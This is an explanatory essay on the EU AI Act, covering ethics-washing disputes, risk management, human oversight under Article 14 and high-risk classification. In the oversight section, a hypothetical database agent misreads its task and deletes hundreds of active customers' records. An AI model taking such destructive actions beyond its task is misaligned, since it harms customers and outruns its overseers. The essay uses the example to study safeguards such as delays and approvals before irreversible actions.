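Ethics washing is the use of voluntary ethical commitments to delay or prevent binding law. Metzinger made this accusation as soon as the guidelines appeared, although he also considered them the best document of their kind in the world. He and Urs Bergmann, who develops algorithms for the online retailer Zalando, had been responsible for defining "red lines", uses of AI that Europe should never allow. Klöver and Fanta report in *No red lines* that the two ran workshops and proposed several red lines for uses on the group's list of "critical concerns", from citizen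 scoring to research on autonomous weapons. Metzinger says that industry members then pushed to delete the term "red lines", and the final version does not contain it.

Companies held 23 of the group's 52 seats, or 26 with their lobby associations, while only four went to ethicists and ten to consumer and civil rights organisations. Ursula Pachl, who represented the European consumer organisation BEUC, also said that industry members played down the risks. She said the head of the lobby group Digitaleurope, who declined to comment, had secured the deletion. Haggstrom (2019), who had worked with Metzinger on passages left out of the final text, shared his view that industry was using ethical debate to buy time. Metzinger later complained that the guidelines' concrete recommendations had "no real normative substance", Times Higher Education reported.

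Smuha replied to such criticism in general terms, without naming Metzinger. She argued that critics of the guidelines' status were blaming the wrong people, because the Commission had asked the group for voluntary guidelines and expert groups have no power to make law. Many EU laws already applied to AI, and nobody had ruled out new ones. The same experts also had to advise on legislation. In June 2019 they urged the Commission to explore binding rules on the critical concerns, and to consider compulsory record-keeping, audits and checks before use for systems that significantly affect people's lives. Smuha therefore saw the guidelines as a step towards a legal framework.

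Smuha also argued that consensus prevented any one interest from imposing its views, and that all the members signed, although each could have written a dissent. But a consensus rule that stops industry from imposing a text also allows industry to block one, so her first argument doesn't fully answer Metzinger, who complained about what had disappeared. However, he went too far in saying that the document no longer had any non-negotiable principles, because it treats human dignity as absolute. It did lose a list of specific uses that a company could check its product against.

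Industry was not behind every deletion. Klöver and Fanta report that two academics, the ethicist Virginia Dignum and the philosopher Luciano Floridi, threatened to leave if the section on long-term risks stayed in. This fits Smuha's recollection that opinions on artificial general intelligence did not divide by interest group.

Later events mostly support Smuha on the main point. The Commission proposed the AI Act two years after the guidelines, so if companies hoped voluntary ethics would prevent legislation, it did not. Most of the deleted red lines also returned in some form, with legal force, through the Act's prohibitions and transparency duties. Any delay the guidelines caused seems to have been short. The group interrupted its discussion of legislation in November 2018 to finish them, but still delivered its policy advice in June 2019.

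However, the path from guidelines to law was less direct than Smuha's account suggests. She had hoped the Commission would use the pilot to inform its policy, but it published its White Paper on AI in February 2020, five months before the group finished revising the list. In *Europe needs more guts when it comes to AI ethics*, published in Tagesspiegel Background, Metzinger and Mark Coeckelbergh, another philosopher in the group, protested that the Commission had taken no direct input from the group and had left its members to read about the White Paper in the press. They called the group's few ethicists a "fig leaf". They praised the White Paper's plan to check AI products before sale as its strongest proposal, but objected that the plan covered only high-risk sectors.

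Metzinger, who had warned in 2019 that the debate about ethics could keep lawmakers from writing a law, was still disappointed after the Commission proposed one. In an interview in Forschung & Lehre's *Geist aus der Flasche* (2021), he said that companies wanted only voluntary commitments and staged sham debates to gain time. He thought industry had one good argument, that strict standards could drive research to countries with lower ones. His main objections to the draft law were that it left out autonomous weapons, which he attributed to the arms lobby, and that it ignored his proposal for a professor of AI ethics at every European university.

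## How did voluntary requirements become legal duties?

The European Commission's *White Paper on Artificial Intelligence* (2020) reported feedback from organisations that had tried out the expert group's 2019 assessment list. According to this feedback, existing law already reflected a number of the seven requirements, but in many sectors no law specifically covered transparency, traceability or human oversight. The Commission suggested closing these gaps for high-risk AI only.

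The Commission's 2020 White Paper on Artificial Intelligence proposed rules in six areas: training data, record-keeping, information, robustness and accuracy, human oversight, and remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in public places. Developers might have to train their systems on data broad enough to cover "all relevant scenarios needed to avoid dangerous situations". They would record how they chose the data and built the system, and in some cases keep the data itself, so that inspectors could trace a bad decision to its source. Results would have to be reproducible. An objective check before sale could cover the algorithm and the data, and a developer whose system failed the check because of its data might have to retrain it in the EU.

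For all other AI, the Commission considered a voluntary quality label whose requirements would bind any company that chose to use it.

In April 2021 the Commission turned this plan into a draft law, with the requirements for high-risk systems in Articles 8 to 15, where they remain today. The draft dropped the quality label, and Article 15 replaced reproducibility with consistent performance. Article 9, on risk management, had no separate counterpart among the White Paper's six kinds of rule. It introduced the idea that the risk remaining in a system must be "acceptable". Smuha notes that regulators elsewhere mostly relied on ethics guidelines and recommendations. According to European Sources Online, the Council settled its position on the draft in December 2022 and Parliament in June 2023, and they reached a compromise six months later.

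Providers outside Europe have the same duties if they sell in the EU, a rule the Commission called "paramount" in 2020. *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy by the law firm Osborne Clarke, shows that the rule is still in the amended Act.

### Which requirements became binding?

The Act has no table that matches the seven requirements to its articles, and several articles serve more than one of them. A reasonable allocation looks like this:

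| Requirement of 2019 | Main articles for high-risk AI | How much of it they cover |
|---|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | 14 | People must be able to oversee the system while it is in use. |
| Technical robustness and safety | 9 and 15 | Most of it, but not reproducibility. |
| Privacy and data governance | 10 | The quality of data. Privacy stays mainly with data-protection law. |
| Transparency | 11, 12 and 13 | Documentation, logs and instructions. Article 50 separately requires providers to tell people that they are dealing with AI. |
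| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | 10 and 16 | Checks for bias, and access for people with disabilities. Consulting those affected stays voluntary. |
| Societal and environmental well-being | None of Articles 8 to 15 | Almost nothing. Article 95 encourages voluntary codes. |
| Accountability | 9, 11, 12 and 17 | Records that an auditor can check, and a quality management system. Articles 85 and 86 add rights to complain and to receive some explanations. |

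Articles 8 to 15 of the Act do not fully implement all seven requirements, although Ferrario (2026) writes in *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* that they do. Providers must consider risks to fundamental rights, and the Act counts environmental protection among the interests it protects, but nothing in those articles limits the electricity a system uses or requires its provider to study the effect on jobs or public debate. Elsewhere, the Act requires the Commission to request standards on documenting and reducing energy use, and providers of general-purpose models to record how much energy their models consume.

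The legislators also gave the seven requirements a weaker name, "seven non-binding ethical principles" (*Recital 27*, in the Future of Life Institute's online edition of the Act). They wanted these principles to serve as a basis for codes of conduct, and encouraged companies and standards bodies to take them into account.

Article 95 of the AI Act provides for voluntary codes of conduct. Under one kind, providers of systems that are not high-risk adopt some or all of the high-risk requirements. The other kind is open to every AI system and can cover the 2019 ethics guidelines, energy-efficient design, diverse development teams, participation by affected people and protection of vulnerable groups. The codes should have clear objectives and indicators of progress, and a company may write its own.

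Joining a code is voluntary, and the Act sets no fine for breaking one. The label proposed in the White Paper would have been stricter, because its requirements would have become binding once a company used it. A company that falsely advertises that it follows a code may still be breaking consumer law.

### Data, records and instructions

The Act's list of high-risk uses includes software that sorts patients arriving at an emergency department by priority. Providers of such software will have to meet the following duties from December 2027.

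Under Article 10, the provider must know where its data came from and how staff labelled and cleaned it, and must check it for gaps and bias. The data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, "to the best extent possible", free of errors and complete. The 2021 draft lacked that qualification, and no large archive of hospital records could have met its requirement for error-free data. The data must also suit the setting where the software will be used, so a provider that trained its software on patients in a city hospital may need more data before selling it to rural clinics.

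Looking for bias can require sensitive data. A provider cannot easily tell whether its software overlooks urgent patients from one ethnic group more often than others unless it knows patients' ethnicity, and data-protection law restricts the use of such information. The Act originally made an exception for providers of high-risk systems. In 2026 the European Parliament and Council moved the exception to a new Article 4a and extended it to deployers and to other AI systems and models. Anyone who relies on it must show that anonymised or synthetic data would not work, limit access to the sensitive data, keep it from other parties, and delete it once they have corrected the bias.

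Article 11 requires technical documentation before sale. Ferrario describes its nine sections, which include the system's intended purpose and development, the choice of performance measures, the risk management system, later changes and the plan for monitoring after sale. The provider must keep this file for ten years. Since the 2026 amendment, small and medium-sized companies and slightly larger firms can use a simplified form, which notified bodies must accept.

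The provider documents how it built the system, and Article 12 also requires the system to log events automatically during use. These logs are meant to help the provider and the hospital recognise dangerous situations and important changes. If a patient with a heart attack waited for three hours, the logs could help investigators find out which version of the software was running and what it recommended. The provider must keep any logs it controls for at least six months.

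The hospital also needs instructions. Article 13 requires them to cover the system's purpose, its accuracy, the known circumstances that could make it dangerous and, where appropriate, its performance for particular groups. They must also help staff interpret the output. If the provider never tested the software on children, for example, the instructions should state this.

### Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity

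Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout the system's life. The European Commission's *Article 15* page explains that the provider must declare the system's level of accuracy and how it was measured, but the article sets no minimum. Its second paragraph, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 15*, requires the Commission to encourage benchmarks and ways to measure these qualities.

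The system must also cope with errors and faults, such as a nurse entering a temperature in the wrong unit. The provider can use the backup systems and fallback plans that the expert group had suggested.

Systems that keep learning can also reinforce their own errors. Suppose the software wrongly gives low priority to older patients with vague symptoms. They wait longer and receive fewer tests, so doctors record fewer serious diagnoses among them. If the software then learns from those records, they will seem to confirm that such patients are not urgent. Article 15 requires providers to eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk of such feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence later inputs. The provider could, for example, have doctors fully examine a random sample of low-priority patients and check the other records against the results.

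The cybersecurity rules cover much the same attacks as the expert group's 2020 list, including poisoned training data and inputs designed to mislead a model. They also cover tampering with ready-made components that a provider uses in training. Since the 2026 amendment, a system that satisfies the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's 2024 law on the security of connected products and software, counts as meeting Article 15's cybersecurity requirements.

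Researchers have criticised how much these duties leave open. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, identify legal shortcomings in the rules for both high-risk systems and general-purpose models. Di Scala, Lathouwers and van Bekkum (2025), in *Bridging the AI Trustworthiness Gap between Functions and Norms*, expect developers to find the Act hard to translate into software, as they did the EU's data-protection law, because it does not come with techniques for them to apply. Technical standards are supposed to supply much of the missing detail.

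### The risk management cycle

Article 9 links the other duties through a risk management system, which the provider must run for as long as the AI system exists and update regularly. According to the amended text in the European Commission's *Article 9*, the provider first identifies known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. The provider then estimates these risks in normal use and under foreseeable misuse, such as staff on a busy night accepting every recommendation without looking at the patient.

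Next, the provider must reduce the risks, starting with the design. For example, it could make the triage software assign high priority to any case the software is uncertain about. Where a risk remains, the provider adds controls, such as an alarm if a low-priority patient's pulse changes suddenly. The provider also provides instructions and training, but a warning in the manual cannot replace a design change that would have removed the danger.

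Testing shows whether these measures work. The provider has to choose its metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" in advance, so it cannot pick favorable ones after seeing the results. For example, it might require 95% confidence that the software misses fewer than 1% of urgent patients. A test on about 300 representative urgent patients would show this only if the software missed none of them. If it missed one, the provider would need a larger test.

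After sale, the provider updates the assessment with data from real use, which may reveal risks that nobody foresaw. The cycle covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design, development or technical information. The software company does not have to solve a shortage of doctors, for example, even though it may endanger the same patients.

### How much risk may remain?

At the end of the cycle, the remaining risk from each hazard and from the system as a whole must be one that "is judged to be acceptable". The law doesn't specify what level of risk is acceptable or who decides. In practice, the provider judges first, and a notified body or an authority may examine its reasoning later.

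Suppose 10,000 urgent patients come to a hospital each year. Nurses wrongly give 300 of them low priority, and the software would do so with 200. A second version of the software, which takes more measurements, would miss only 150. The first version is clearly better than the nurses, but Article 9 requires providers to reduce risk through design as far as "technically feasible", so the provider would need a good reason not to build the second. It might argue that the extra measurements delay treatment for everyone. Even with the second version, 150 people a year would still wait when they should not, and Article 9 does not settle whether that is acceptable.

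Effects on fundamental rights are even harder to judge. If the software missed 1.3% of urgent cases among men and 1.7% among women, engineers could measure the gap precisely but would have no legal scale for deciding whether it was too large.

During the negotiations, according to an analysis summarised by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, the Commission wanted providers to reduce risks "as far as possible" through design and development, while Parliament wanted to take into account what is "reasonably" acceptable. The analysis favours Parliament's version because it better fits the aim of a proportionate burden. Taken literally, the Commission's wording sets no limit on the duty, because a provider can nearly always run one more test. The final text limits the duty to risks that providers can reasonably reduce and replaces "possible" with "technically feasible", but it does not mention cost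 or define "acceptable".

This omission is defensible because no single figure could suit lifts, exam marking and emergency medicine, and EU product law often leaves such judgements to manufacturers. The medical-device rules, for example, set no general limit on deaths or injuries, but they do require manufacturers to weigh the risks against the benefit to patients. Article 9 requires no equivalent comparison, so two careful providers could disagree about what to weigh. *Risk reasonableness and residual harm under the EU AI Act* calls for further guidance and delegated acts to keep the Act's safeguards effective as technology changes.

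### Is acceptable risk the same as trustworthiness?

In *Trustworthy artificial intelligence and the European Union AI act*, Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt (2023) object to the idea of acceptable risk itself. They argue that the Commission's 2021 draft confused trustworthiness with acceptable risk by treating AI as trustworthy once experts had found its risks acceptable. The draft banned "unacceptable" risks, required the remaining risk in high-risk systems to be "acceptable", and relied on an assessment before sale to ensure "a high level of trustworthiness".

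Part of their objection is about who decides how much risk is acceptable. Developers mostly assess their own systems, although they have a financial interest in selling them, and many high-risk systems need no outside auditor. The draft gave roles to providers, users, distributors and notified bodies, but none to the people affected by a system's decisions. A patient in the waiting room bears the risk of the triage software but has no say in whether that risk is acceptable.

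They also argue that trustworthiness develops over time, through repeated controls, communication and accountability, so nobody can certify it before a system goes on sale. People may also trust a system more or less than it deserves. For example, the presence of a human supervisor may reassure the public even if that person has little or no effect on the decisions.

Laux and colleagues reviewed 71 papers, 33 of them empirical, to see what affects trust in public-sector AI. In one Japanese study, people had less initial trust in a government chatbot for questions about parental support than for questions about sorting waste. The draft AI Act classed neither use as high-risk, so its risk tiers can miss differences that matter to the public. But none of the empirical studies in the final comparison had participants from the EU, so they are weak evidence of how Europeans will react to the Act.

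*How the EU AI Act Seeks to Establish an Epistemic Environment of Trust* (Ho and Caals, 2024) instead treats risk as a basis for assigning signs of trustworthiness, such as the CE mark, within a larger system of certification and human oversight. Passengers do not inspect a lift's brakes before they step in, but they can reasonably rely on the mark if someone competent supervises the process behind it. On this reading, trustworthiness depends on the whole system and not only on the provider's assessment of risk.

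The objection about timing is also weaker than it looks, because even the 2021 draft required continuous risk management and monitoring after sale. The assessment before sale was never meant to be final. The Commission did not invent the vocabulary of acceptability either. As Laux and colleagues acknowledge, the 2019 guidelines already referred to "unacceptable harm", although the White Paper did not use acceptability of risk as a test.

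A later paper, *Beyond trustworthy AI*, points out that the Act promotes the uptake of trustworthy AI without setting an explicit goal for human trust. If so, failing to raise public trust would not strictly be a failure of the Act. But in the White Paper, the Commission described lack of trust as a main obstacle to wider use of AI and wanted a legal framework to give citizens confidence.

The criticism about who decides whether a risk is acceptable has held up best. Unlike the draft, the final Act gives affected people the right to complain and, for certain decisions, to receive an explanation, but these rights help mainly after something has gone wrong. Article 9 still does not require providers to consult affected people, such as patients, before judging the remaining risk acceptable.

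### When does a changed system become a new one?

The White Paper said that systems that learn might need repeated assessments. The Act requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification", a change that the provider did not plan for in the first assessment and that either affects compliance with the requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. Changes that the provider planned and had assessed at the start do not count, so a system can keep learning within limits set in advance.

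The boundary is not entirely clear, because the definition covers only changes that actually affect compliance, while the recital explaining it refers to any change that "may affect" compliance. The definition carries more legal weight, but a cautious provider might follow the recital.

Ferrario, a researcher in Zurich, uses triage software to show how a dispute could arise. An outbreak of respiratory disease mainly affects older patients, so the provider retrains the software overnight for about a month. It adds rules to reduce age bias and a feature that explains what would have changed a patient's priority. Hospital engineers also make changes without the provider's direct oversight. Accuracy stays stable, but the explanations become useless because they look alike for different patients. The provider insists it is still the same system, while many doctors want a full new assessment.

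Much of the legal position depends on what the provider planned at the start. The hospital's role can also change, because an organisation that substantially modifies a high-risk system becomes its provider and takes on the provider's duties. The 2026 amendment specifies the help the new provider can expect from the original company, including documentation, information about known failures, and access for testing.

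Ferrario proposes a more general test, adapted from a philosophical theory of what makes two artefacts the same. By this test, two systems are the same if they match in function, in their commitments on matters such as accuracy and fairness, and in how well they meet those commitments at a given time. In the triage case, the new fairness rules and explanations changed the commitments, so the old system no longer exists unless the provider had planned for these changes.

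The same test can compare two copies of a system at one moment, a comparison for which the Act has no criterion. In Ferrario's example, the provider has sold licences to twelve healthcare institutions. If one copy proves dangerous, the authorities must decide whether the other eleven are the same system and need the same correction. Medical-device law has rules on when two devices are equivalent, but they apply to whole devices, not to the AI inside them. Other systems on the Act's list of high-risk uses may have no such rules.

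Regulators can assess a single system that changes over time without a theory of identity, because product law already has the concept of substantial modification. For machinery, this means an unplanned change that creates a new hazard or increases an existing risk, which inspectors can apply directly. Ferrario accepts that such a test may be all a provider needs, and offers the theory as an aid to auditors, not as a tested procedure. But the test does not help an authority decide which of twelve hospitals to warn.

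To make the test practical, Ferrario suggests combining measures such as accuracy, safety and fairness into a few overall levels, like the star ratings for car safety. Small changes within a level would not matter, but a fall to a lower one could trigger a new assessment. But an overall score can hide a serious decline. For example, triage software could become less fair to older patients and stay at the same level because it became more accurate for everyone else. Ferrario proposes that providers declare and justify the weight they give each measure, though they would still choose the weights.

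## Can a human overseer control an autonomous system?

A high-risk system still carries some risk after its provider has designed, tested and documented it, so the AI Act relies partly on people to catch problems while the system is running. Article 14 calls this human oversight. Autonomy makes oversight harder because people have less reason to pay attention to a system that acts by itself, and less time to step in.

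### In the loop, on the loop, in command

The High-Level Expert Group's 2019 guidelines describe three forms of oversight. A human in the loop can intervene in every decision the system makes, like a recruiter who confirms each rejection before it is sent to the applicant. A human on the loop can intervene while the system is being designed and monitors it in operation, like a supervisor who watches ten warehouse robots on a screen. A human in command oversees the system's activity as a whole, including its wider effects on society, and decides whether and when to use it, like a warehouse manager who keeps the robots out of aisles where people work.

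According to the guidelines, human intervention in every decision is often neither possible nor desirable. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) notes that oversight models of this kind assume a classifier, a program that sorts cases and passes the result to a person. A software agent that edits files or books travel, by contrast, has usually made many decisions before anyone sees a result.

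### What Article 14 requires

The European Commission's *Article 14* places the first duty on the provider, which must design a high-risk system, including its interface, so that people can oversee it effectively while it is running. The safeguards must suit the system's risks, autonomy and setting. The provider can build them into the system, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. For example, a maker of hiring software might show recruiters why a candidate ranks low and instruct employers to review a sample of rejections.

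Article 14 does not mention the three forms of 2019. It lists what the system must enable its overseers to do, "as appropriate and proportionate":

- understand the system's abilities and limits well enough to monitor it and notice faults;
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
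- intervene, or bring the system to a halt in a safe state with a stop button or something similar.

The duty to keep overseers aware of automation bias is the weakest of these, since people can know about a bias and still have it. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) turns this duty into more practical questions, such as whether the software offers several alternatives instead of a single prediction and whether more than one person oversees each case.

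The Act bars deployers of remote biometric identification systems from acting on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately confirmed it. The second check is less useful if both reviewers tend to make the same mistakes. If each wrongly confirms one false match in five and their errors are independent, both will confirm only one in 25, but if they are misled by the same resemblance, the second reviewer adds little. The rule also has a large exception for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, where it does not apply if it is considered disproportionate under EU or national law. A false match in these fields can deprive someone of their liberty.

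The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A night-shift worker who needs a manager's permission to stop a robot does not have that authority. The deployer must suspend use and inform the provider or distributor and the authorities without undue delay if it has reason to think that the system presents a risk even when staff follow the instructions.

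*Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) reads Article 14 as requiring only that a human be able to override the system, not that one be present. That is a fair reading of Article 14 alone, but Article 26 still requires the deployer to assign someone to oversee the system. Deployers may otherwise organise their staff as they choose, and neither article limits how many machines one person may supervise. Appointing an overseer does not by itself take a system out of the high-risk tier.

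### How much time does a person have?

Suppose a warehouse robot drives at 1.5 metres per second, a brisk walking pace, and brakes at 1.5 metres per second squared. A supervisor watching by video needs 3 seconds to notice a fault, decide what to do and press the stop button. With v for speed, t for the supervisor's reaction time and a for the rate of braking, the robot stops after

d = vt + v²/(2a) = 1.5 × 3 + 1.5²/(2 × 1.5) = 5.25 metres

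If a worker steps out 2 metres ahead, the supervisor cannot prevent the collision. The robot's own sensors might, because braking takes up only 0.75 metres of the total stopping distance. The supervisor could stop the robot within 2 metres only if it were driving at about 0.6 metres per second or slower, less than half walking pace.

In 2018, a self-driving car in the United States killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg. According to The Parliament Magazine, the car alerted its operator to take over only 0.2 seconds before the impact. A car going 60 kilometres an hour travels little more than 3 metres in that time, so an operator who is supposed to take over has to be watching before the alert. The car had been in autonomous mode for just under 20 minutes, which the magazine considers long enough for an operator to become complacent.

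A software agent can take many actions in the time a person needs to read its log. Suppose an agent is cleaning up a customer database at five deletions a second, misunderstands its task and starts deleting active customers. If its supervisor needs 30 seconds to notice and another 10 to stop it, the agent will have deleted 200 of their records. Twenty agents with the same fault would have deleted 4,000. The supervisor could approve every deletion instead, but at 10 seconds each, checking one hour of the agent's work would take 50 hours.

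Better design can restore some of the supervisor's control. If each deletion becomes final only after a minute, the supervisor can still cancel all 200. The agent could also ask for approval only before irreversible actions. If those make up one action in 1,000, the supervisor would have 18 an hour to check and could spend a minute on each.

| Form of oversight | Warehouse robot | Database agent | Hiring software |
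|---|---|---|---|
| In the loop | Not while it is driving | Only for rare, irreversible actions | Possible for every decision |
| On the loop | Only at low speed, or for faults that develop slowly | Only with a delay before actions become final | Possible |
| In command | Possible | Possible | Possible |

The faster a system acts, the more its human overseers have to rely on decisions made before it starts, such as a robot's speed limit or how long an agent waits before acting.

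### Do professionals correct discriminatory advice?

A recruiter using hiring software has minutes to decide, so time is not the main obstacle. The Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether people in that position correct a biased system. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, describes the experiment, which involved 1,411 professionals in human resources and banking in Italy and Germany.

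First, 528 members of the public played the applicants. They did timed sums, as a stand-in for job performance, and decided how much of a loan to repay. The researchers trained two kinds of AI on the results. The "fair" AI left out gender and nationality, while the "generic" AI used both and favoured men strongly and Germans less strongly.

Each professional then chose between two applicants 12 times. Of the professionals, 460 had no AI, 474 had advice from the fair AI and 477 from the generic one. The researchers told the last group plainly that relying on the AI might lead them to discriminate.

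The warning seems to have had little effect, because the professionals followed the discriminatory AI as readily as the fair one. They followed neither very closely. Even when the AI rated one applicant two grades above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

The AI's advice still changed the outcome. The professionals tended to favour women without AI, showed no such preference with the fair AI, and tended to favour men with the generic AI. The longer report, *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), finds this reversal among male professionals. The generic AI also made Italian applicants less likely to succeed, while the fair AI did not change German professionals' bias against Italians.

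Gaudeul and colleagues call this algorithm aversion, a reluctance to take a machine's advice, and say that they did not observe automation bias. If they are right, Article 14's warning about over-reliance would not have helped much here. The professionals often overrode the AI, but partly to suit their own preferences, and ignoring advice for the wrong reasons is no better a safeguard than always accepting it.

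The payment scheme may have made the results worse than they would be in a company that takes fairness seriously. Participants earned more if the applicants they chose performed well, but nothing for being fair. The discriminatory advice was also more profitable. Bankers who followed it would have got back about 120 points for every 100 they lent, compared with 115 for those following the fair AI's advice and 109 for those deciding without AI. But real employers reward performance too, and the 13 participants who gave interviews generally put their company's interests first. The Joint Research Centre concludes in *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (EU Policy Lab, 2025) that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination. It wants organisations to monitor the results of decisions made with AI and to give staff guidelines on when to override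 the AI.

### Studies of automation bias

In medicine, researchers have found the over-reliance that Article 14 anticipates. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, after at least two weeks, with an AI's estimate. The AI improved their performance overall, but experts who had been right the first time switched to wrong answers on the AI's advice at a rate of about 7%. Time pressure did not make this more frequent, but it made the resulting errors larger. More experienced experts depended less on the AI.

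*Doctrine as a Fixed Point* cites a figure that looks far worse, from a randomised study in which 40 clinicians looked for torn knee ligaments in MRI scans. Automation bias accounted for 45.5% of the errors they made with AI assistance. This figure is a share of errors and would be high even if the clinicians made very few, so it can't be compared with the earlier percentage. Neither study justifies removing the AI, and the pathologists did better with it.

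The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI's labels. They were less likely to correct a wrong label if doing so took extra work, or if they had a favourable view of AI. An interface that lets overseers accept a recommendation with one click but requires a written reason to reject it would therefore discourage the corrections that Article 14 is meant to allow.

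The choice of overseer may also make a difference. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compares people from the US Military Academy at West Point with the general public on easy identification tasks where the AI gave wrong advice. After adjusting for age, sex, trust in AI and performance in practice rounds, the West Point group's odds of following the wrong advice were about 60% lower (logistic regression coefficient −0.937), though the margin of error is wide, from roughly 20% to 80%. This gives some support to Article 26's requirement for competent overseers, but it cannot show whether the academy trains people to resist bad advice or admits people who already do.

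### Supervising an agent

Coding agents write, run and revise programs with little help, leaving the user to judge the finished work. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people programming tasks with such an agent. Its code was sometimes correct, sometimes had a defect that passed the available checks, and sometimes had a defect that made the checks fail. The researchers recorded where participants looked, what they clicked and how their bodies responded.

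Participants readily spotted the visible failures but often missed the silent defects, and were often highly confident when they missed them. Some ran only generic checks that could not have revealed the problem, and others found evidence of it but misread it. In earlier interviews with 12 regular AI users, one described scrolling through YouTube while an agent worked in the background.

Clicking, prompting and approving are therefore poor evidence of oversight, because a person can do all of these without examining the work. No one can tell from a log of 500 approvals whether the employee understood any of them. The study also suggests making silent faults visible. For example, the database agent could stop and raise an alarm before deleting the record of any customer who placed an order in the past month.

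How far this applies to ordinary work is uncertain. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) notes that most work on oversight is either conceptual or relies largely on artificial checking tasks, and that research on how people oversee AI in real settings is only beginning. An engineer who has to maintain the code for years may check it more carefully than a laboratory volunteer would, or less carefully if the agent has been right many times before.

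### Does the overseer take the blame?

A rule that requires human oversight could do harm if people are unreliable overseers. Ben Green (2021) made this argument in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, after surveying 41 such policies. He found that people cannot perform the oversight the policies expect. The policies nevertheless create a false sense of security, which legitimises flawed algorithms that governments might otherwise have rejected. They also let vendors and agencies escape responsibility for the harm, because a person had the final say.

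A recruiter who has to review 400 applications in an eight-hour day has 72 seconds for each. If the software ranks women too low, the recruiter will approve its rejections with almost no chance of noticing, because each one may look reasonable by itself and the bias appears only across hundreds of them. The employer can still say that a human made every decision, and the vendor can point to instructions that required a review. But the recruiter meets neither part of the tracing condition described in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, under which responsibility belongs to someone who understood the system's behaviour and could influence it.

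Defenders of the Act reply that oversight is only one of several safeguards. Under Article 14, it addresses in particular the risks that remain despite the Act's other requirements. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) notes that these requirements include risk management, data governance and accuracy. Practitioners quoted in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* also say that oversight is not meant to be a catchall. The provider of the hiring software must look for bias in its data whether or not a recruiter checks the results, and an employer that gives recruiters 72 seconds per application may be failing to provide the "necessary support" that Article 26 requires.

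This is a good answer to the charge that the Act uses oversight to excuse a bad system, but a weaker one to Green's point about evidence. When a provider judges under Article 9 that the remaining risk is acceptable, it may count human reviewers as a safeguard, and Article 14 does not expressly require it to measure how many errors they catch.

Green wants government agencies to justify using an algorithm and to show evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public would then review the case, and the agency could adopt the algorithm only after democratic approval. The AI Act requires no such approval, but a provider or deployer could gather the evidence voluntarily. An employer might insert 100 known errors into the recruiter's queue and count how many the recruiter corrects. If the recruiter corrects 60, and the software makes 200 similar mistakes a year, about 80 will get through,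 and the provider should judge the remaining risk by that number.

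## When does an autonomous system count as high-risk?

The AI Act classifies systems by their purpose and by what happens if they fail. Autonomy is not one of the criteria, although it sometimes affects the classification. A robot that patrols a heating plant with nobody steering it can therefore stay out of the high-risk tier, while a program that only ranks job applicants for a recruiter falls into it.

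Article 6 has two routes into the high-risk tier, and a provider has to check both:

1. Work out the system's intended purpose from everything the provider tells customers about it.
2. Compare that purpose with the uses listed in Annex III. If one of them matches, the system is high-risk, unless it qualifies for one of four exceptions and does not profile people.
3. Check whether the system is a product under one of the safety laws in Annex I, or a safety component of such a product.
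4. If it is, check whether that law requires a third party to assess the product. If so, the system is high-risk, and the exceptions in step 2 do not help.

The Commission was supposed to explain these steps, with practical examples, by 2 February 2026, but it missed that date (Bollard, King and colleagues, *High Risk AI System Guidance Published*, 2026). It published its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) on 19 May and took public comments until 23 July. According to *Draft high risk guidelines*, an article in the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded, the Commission planned to adopt the final version by the end of 2026. It does not appear to have done so by 6 December, so its answers are still provisional. Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka, still lists the guidelines as a draft on a page that already takes account of the July amendment.

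### Listed uses

Annex III lists eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit and public benefits, law enforcement, migration and border control, and justice and elections. A system in one of these areas counts as high-risk only if its specific use is listed under that area. For example, software that decides which students to admit is on the list, but a chatbot that tells students when the library opens is not. The European Commission treats the list as exhaustive, though it must review it every year and can add to it by delegated act.

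Most of the listed uses involve judging people, and there a system can be high-risk even if it only advises. Machines that act by themselves are more likely to fall under critical infrastructure, which covers road traffic, digital infrastructure and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. Only safety components count in this area. (Safety components in nuclear energy production are outside it altogether, because other EU law covers them.)

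In the Commission's examples, a system that monitors traffic and adjusts the traffic lights is high-risk. A platform that analyses the same traffic to improve its flow is not, because it does not directly change anything on the road. Autonomy matters indirectly, since software that controls the lights has a safety role that software advising an engineer may lack. But autonomy is not a reliable guide, because a real-time translation tool that controls nothing is also high-risk in the draft if it helps a control centre talk to drivers.

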